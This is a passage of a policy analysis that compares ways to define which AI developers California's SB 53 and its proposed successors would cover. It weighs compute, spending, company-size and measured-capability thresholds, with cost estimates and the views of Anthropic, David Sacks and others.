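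*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That power would need new legislation, as would the other recommendations that go beyond existing law.

The phrase "baseline standards for all AI developers" may be the most important part of the press release for an ordinary business, because taken literally it would give duties to companies far below 10^26 operations. But the release also describes the oversight as for "powerful AI models", so the reach of any standards would depend on how legislators defined a developer.

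Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 followed on December 7. The bill would tighten SB 53, lower its threshold to 10^25, and place outside evaluators within the companies, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 and a companion bill as carrying out the November report's recommendations and in places going further. The lower threshold might come from the report, which would support McCandlish, or it might be one of the additions.

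A federal law could override the bill. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### California's yearly review of the definitions

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions is separate from the November report. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for the reviews. A recommendation doesn't change the law, so the 10^26 threshold remains in force until legislators vote to replace it.

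The California Department of Technology quotes the purpose of each definition. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced frontier developers.

These purposes could support either lowering or raising the threshold. Anthropic says some of its models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is a reason to lower it. If other developers' leading models take ten times as many, that is a reason to raise it.

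The department must also weigh three practical criteria. The current threshold does well on one of them and less well on the others:

- **Early determination.** A developer should be able to tell before training or release whether the law applies. Compute does well here, because a developer can work out the total from its plans.
- **Simplicity.** One number is simple, but the developer still has to decide whether to count synthetic data, failed runs and another company's earlier training.
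- **Outside verification.** People other than the developer should be able to check. They mostly can't at present, because the large laboratories keep their totals secret.

The department also has to consider input from academics, industry, government and developers of open-source models, but its comment period closed before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who each alternative would add or drop

The comparisons below are with the current version of SB 53. The developers named come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and some may already have crossed 10^26 operations.

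| Test | Who it would add | Who it would drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25, large developers only | Probably Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco | Nobody, if smaller developers above 10^26 keep their lighter duties |
| 10^25, any size | The same companies, and smaller developers such as a start-up with a 3 × 10^25 model | Nobody |
| Spending | Developers with expensive projects below 10^26 | A few that train above 10^26 cheaply or on chips they already own |
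| Company size alone | Large technology companies whose models are below 10^26 | Small companies with very large models |
| Measured capability | Developers whose models perform well with less than 10^26 | Developers whose only models above 10^26 perform poorly |

California could apply its law only to companies with enough of a connection to the state, which might exclude some of the foreign ones.

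### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. If "large" still meant revenue above $500 million, as it does in SB 53, the proposal would add few companies. Most companies in the first row have far more revenue than that. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which Epoch AI also puts above 10^25, would be covered only if their revenue exceeded $500 million.

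The change would affect models more than companies. Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report for a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, which SB 53 doesn't require. So a company that proposes this rule would add to its own paperwork as well as its competitors'.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would cover too many companies. In October he criticised a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold, which he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

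Sacks added in November that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is a fair point about fixed costs, because a safety framework takes about as much effort to write at a company of 60 people as at one of 60,000.

The rule's reach would depend on whether it keeps a company-size test. Renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million at October 2026 prices. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and more could if computation became cheaper, so without a size test the number of start-ups above the threshold could grow a lot. A $500 million revenue test would exempt start-ups from the main duties until they became large companies.

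Even without a size test, the claim that the threshold would reach "most of Silicon Valley" is still hard to justify. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had only 12 developers with models trained on at least 10^25 FLOP. Most technology companies build products on models that others trained, and cheaper chips would not turn them into developers of large models.

A lower threshold could reach businesses that fine-tune other companies' models, if the law counts the compute used to train the original model. Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in revenue fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, to answer customers' questions. With the threshold at 10^26, the result can't be a frontier model unless the retailer adds an enormous amount of training. With the threshold at 10^25, it would be a frontier model if the law counted Meta's compute as well as the retailer's.

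SB 53 does not cover the retailer because the law applies only if the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. A new law that lowered the threshold and left out this condition could cover many ordinary companies. Adding a revenue test would exempt the small companies among them, but not the retailer.

Under AB 1's lower threshold, a start-up that has $40 million in revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would also become a frontier developer with the lighter duties, if the rest of SB 53's definitions stayed the same. The bank's model, at 8.4 × 10^22 operations, would still be at less than a hundredth of the threshold.

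### How much compute do leading models take?

Sacks argues that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models take, which he puts at roughly 10^27. Published figures are lower.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, according to Sacks | About 10^27 | His statement in November 2026 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Disclosed by Anthropic |
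| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed by Meta |

A run of 10^27 operations is possible. At 40% utilisation, it would take 325,000 H100s about 90 days, and renting them would cost about $1.9 billion, which the largest developers can afford. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in summer 2025, one would have reached 10^27 operations within about five months.

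So Sacks may be right about some developer's largest model, but 10^27 looks too high as a figure for leading models in general. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a tenth of that, including some that advanced the frontier. For these models, the proposed threshold is too low to mark the frontier, but by less than a factor of ten. Sacks spoke four days before Anthropic disclosed this, when outsiders generally thought its models took more.

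If the threshold were 10^27, no developer would be publicly known to be covered. Even xAI, the clearest case under the current law, would fall below it by Epoch AI's estimates.

Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would avoid having to choose a permanent number. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, which would cover GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's estimate. If some developer has reached 10^27, the threshold would be 10^26, the same as it is now.

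But a developer could not apply this rule without knowing its competitors' secret compute totals. A rival might also change the threshold while the developer's model was still in training. A regulator could solve the second problem by publishing a new threshold once a year, but it would need confidential reports from developers to calculate it.

### Thresholds based on spending

Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses a two-part spending test instead of a compute threshold: $100 million or more over the past year and at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

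Five million dollars is not much to spend on a large model. At $2.74 an hour, it rents about 1.8 million H100-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and had reported direct costs of about $5.6 million. It would therefore meet this part of the test, even though it used about one-thirtieth of the compute set by the American threshold. The $100 million yearly minimum then excludes most smaller developers.

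A company that trains a model above 10^26 would usually meet both parts, especially if staff and experiments count as spending. The main exception is a company that bought its chips in an earlier year. Depending on the accounting rules, its spending in the year of the training run could be mostly electricity and salaries.

A spending test has one advantage for small companies, because falling chip prices do not bring more of them within its scope. But it misses efficient models sooner than a compute threshold does. If training methods improve 2.8-fold a year, which matches the eight-month halving, and computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $6.5 million in two years. The cost could fall more slowly, since H100 rental prices rose during 2026.

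Legislators also have to decide which prices to use. SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned versions of large models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning began.

A fixed reference price keeps a developer from escaping the law by getting a discount, but it makes coverage depend on when the work starts. A fine-tuning job of 4.5 million H100-hours would have cost about $7.7 million at the one-year contract price of October 2025, below the threshold, and $10.6 million at the price of March 2026, above it.

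A developer can easily know its budget in advance, so it can tell early whether it will meet this type of threshold. Outsiders would find a budget at least as hard to verify as compute, because a large company can divide the cost of data, staff and chips among several projects.

### Thresholds based on company size

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how many measures of size are available. Besides compute above 10^26, its list of tests includes:

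- a valuation above $10 billion, if AI makes up a substantial part of the company's value or operations
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI-enabled products or services
- more than 500 employees worldwide working on AI

The capital test would catch a well-funded new laboratory with no revenue yet, which has only the lighter duties under SB 53.

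Used alone, these tests would also add Microsoft, which had no recent model above 10^25 when Epoch AI reviewed its releases in 2025. The revenue test might also cover a large online shop that has never trained a language model, if "AI-enabled" includes product recommendations and the shop earns $500 million from them. The initiative separately requires that the company develop or control systems with frontier capabilities, which should exclude the shop.

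Size is fairly simple to determine. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue and valuation, though they know less about private companies. The larger weakness is that size is a poor indicator of what a company's models can do. A law based only on size might cover a large bank with a chatbot but would exclude a company with 40 employees and a very capable model.

### Thresholds based on measured capability

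A capability threshold would apply to models that can do certain dangerous things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or that reach a set score on agreed tests. This would address the objection about better algorithms, because a strong model would count even if it took only 10^24 operations to train or was distilled from a larger one.

A performance test could add developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, if their newest models score well enough. It could also drop Grok-3, which is above 10^26. That model dates from February 2025 and would probably fail a test that required performance near the current frontier.

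This approach does badly on two of California's criteria. A developer can't be sure how a model will score before training it, and a regulator would have to choose the tests, keep them secret and replace them as models improved. Outsiders can test a released model, so its score is easier to verify than its training compute. But they can't test a model that a company keeps for internal use, such as the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face case.

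Pre-training loss is a possible compromise. A developer can forecast a model's loss from its training plan, and a better training method lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. Anthropic published relative loss figures for its own models in December 2026. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests using such figures as one of several measures for controlling the pace of AI development.

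Before a law could use loss as a threshold, developers would have to measure it on the same text, and that text would have to stay out of their training data. Loss after pre-training also reflects little of what a model learns later, so two models with the same loss could have very different hacking skills after reinforcement learning.

A law can also combine these measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended considering early risk evaluations and a model's effects in use alongside compute. A legislature could keep 10^26 as the automatic trigger and let a regulator designate a model below it that performs like those above it, much as the European Commission can. That would add the developers of a few unusually capable models without changing the status of a company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers. Those developers would be less certain before training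 whether the law would cover them, because the regulator could decide after the model was finished.
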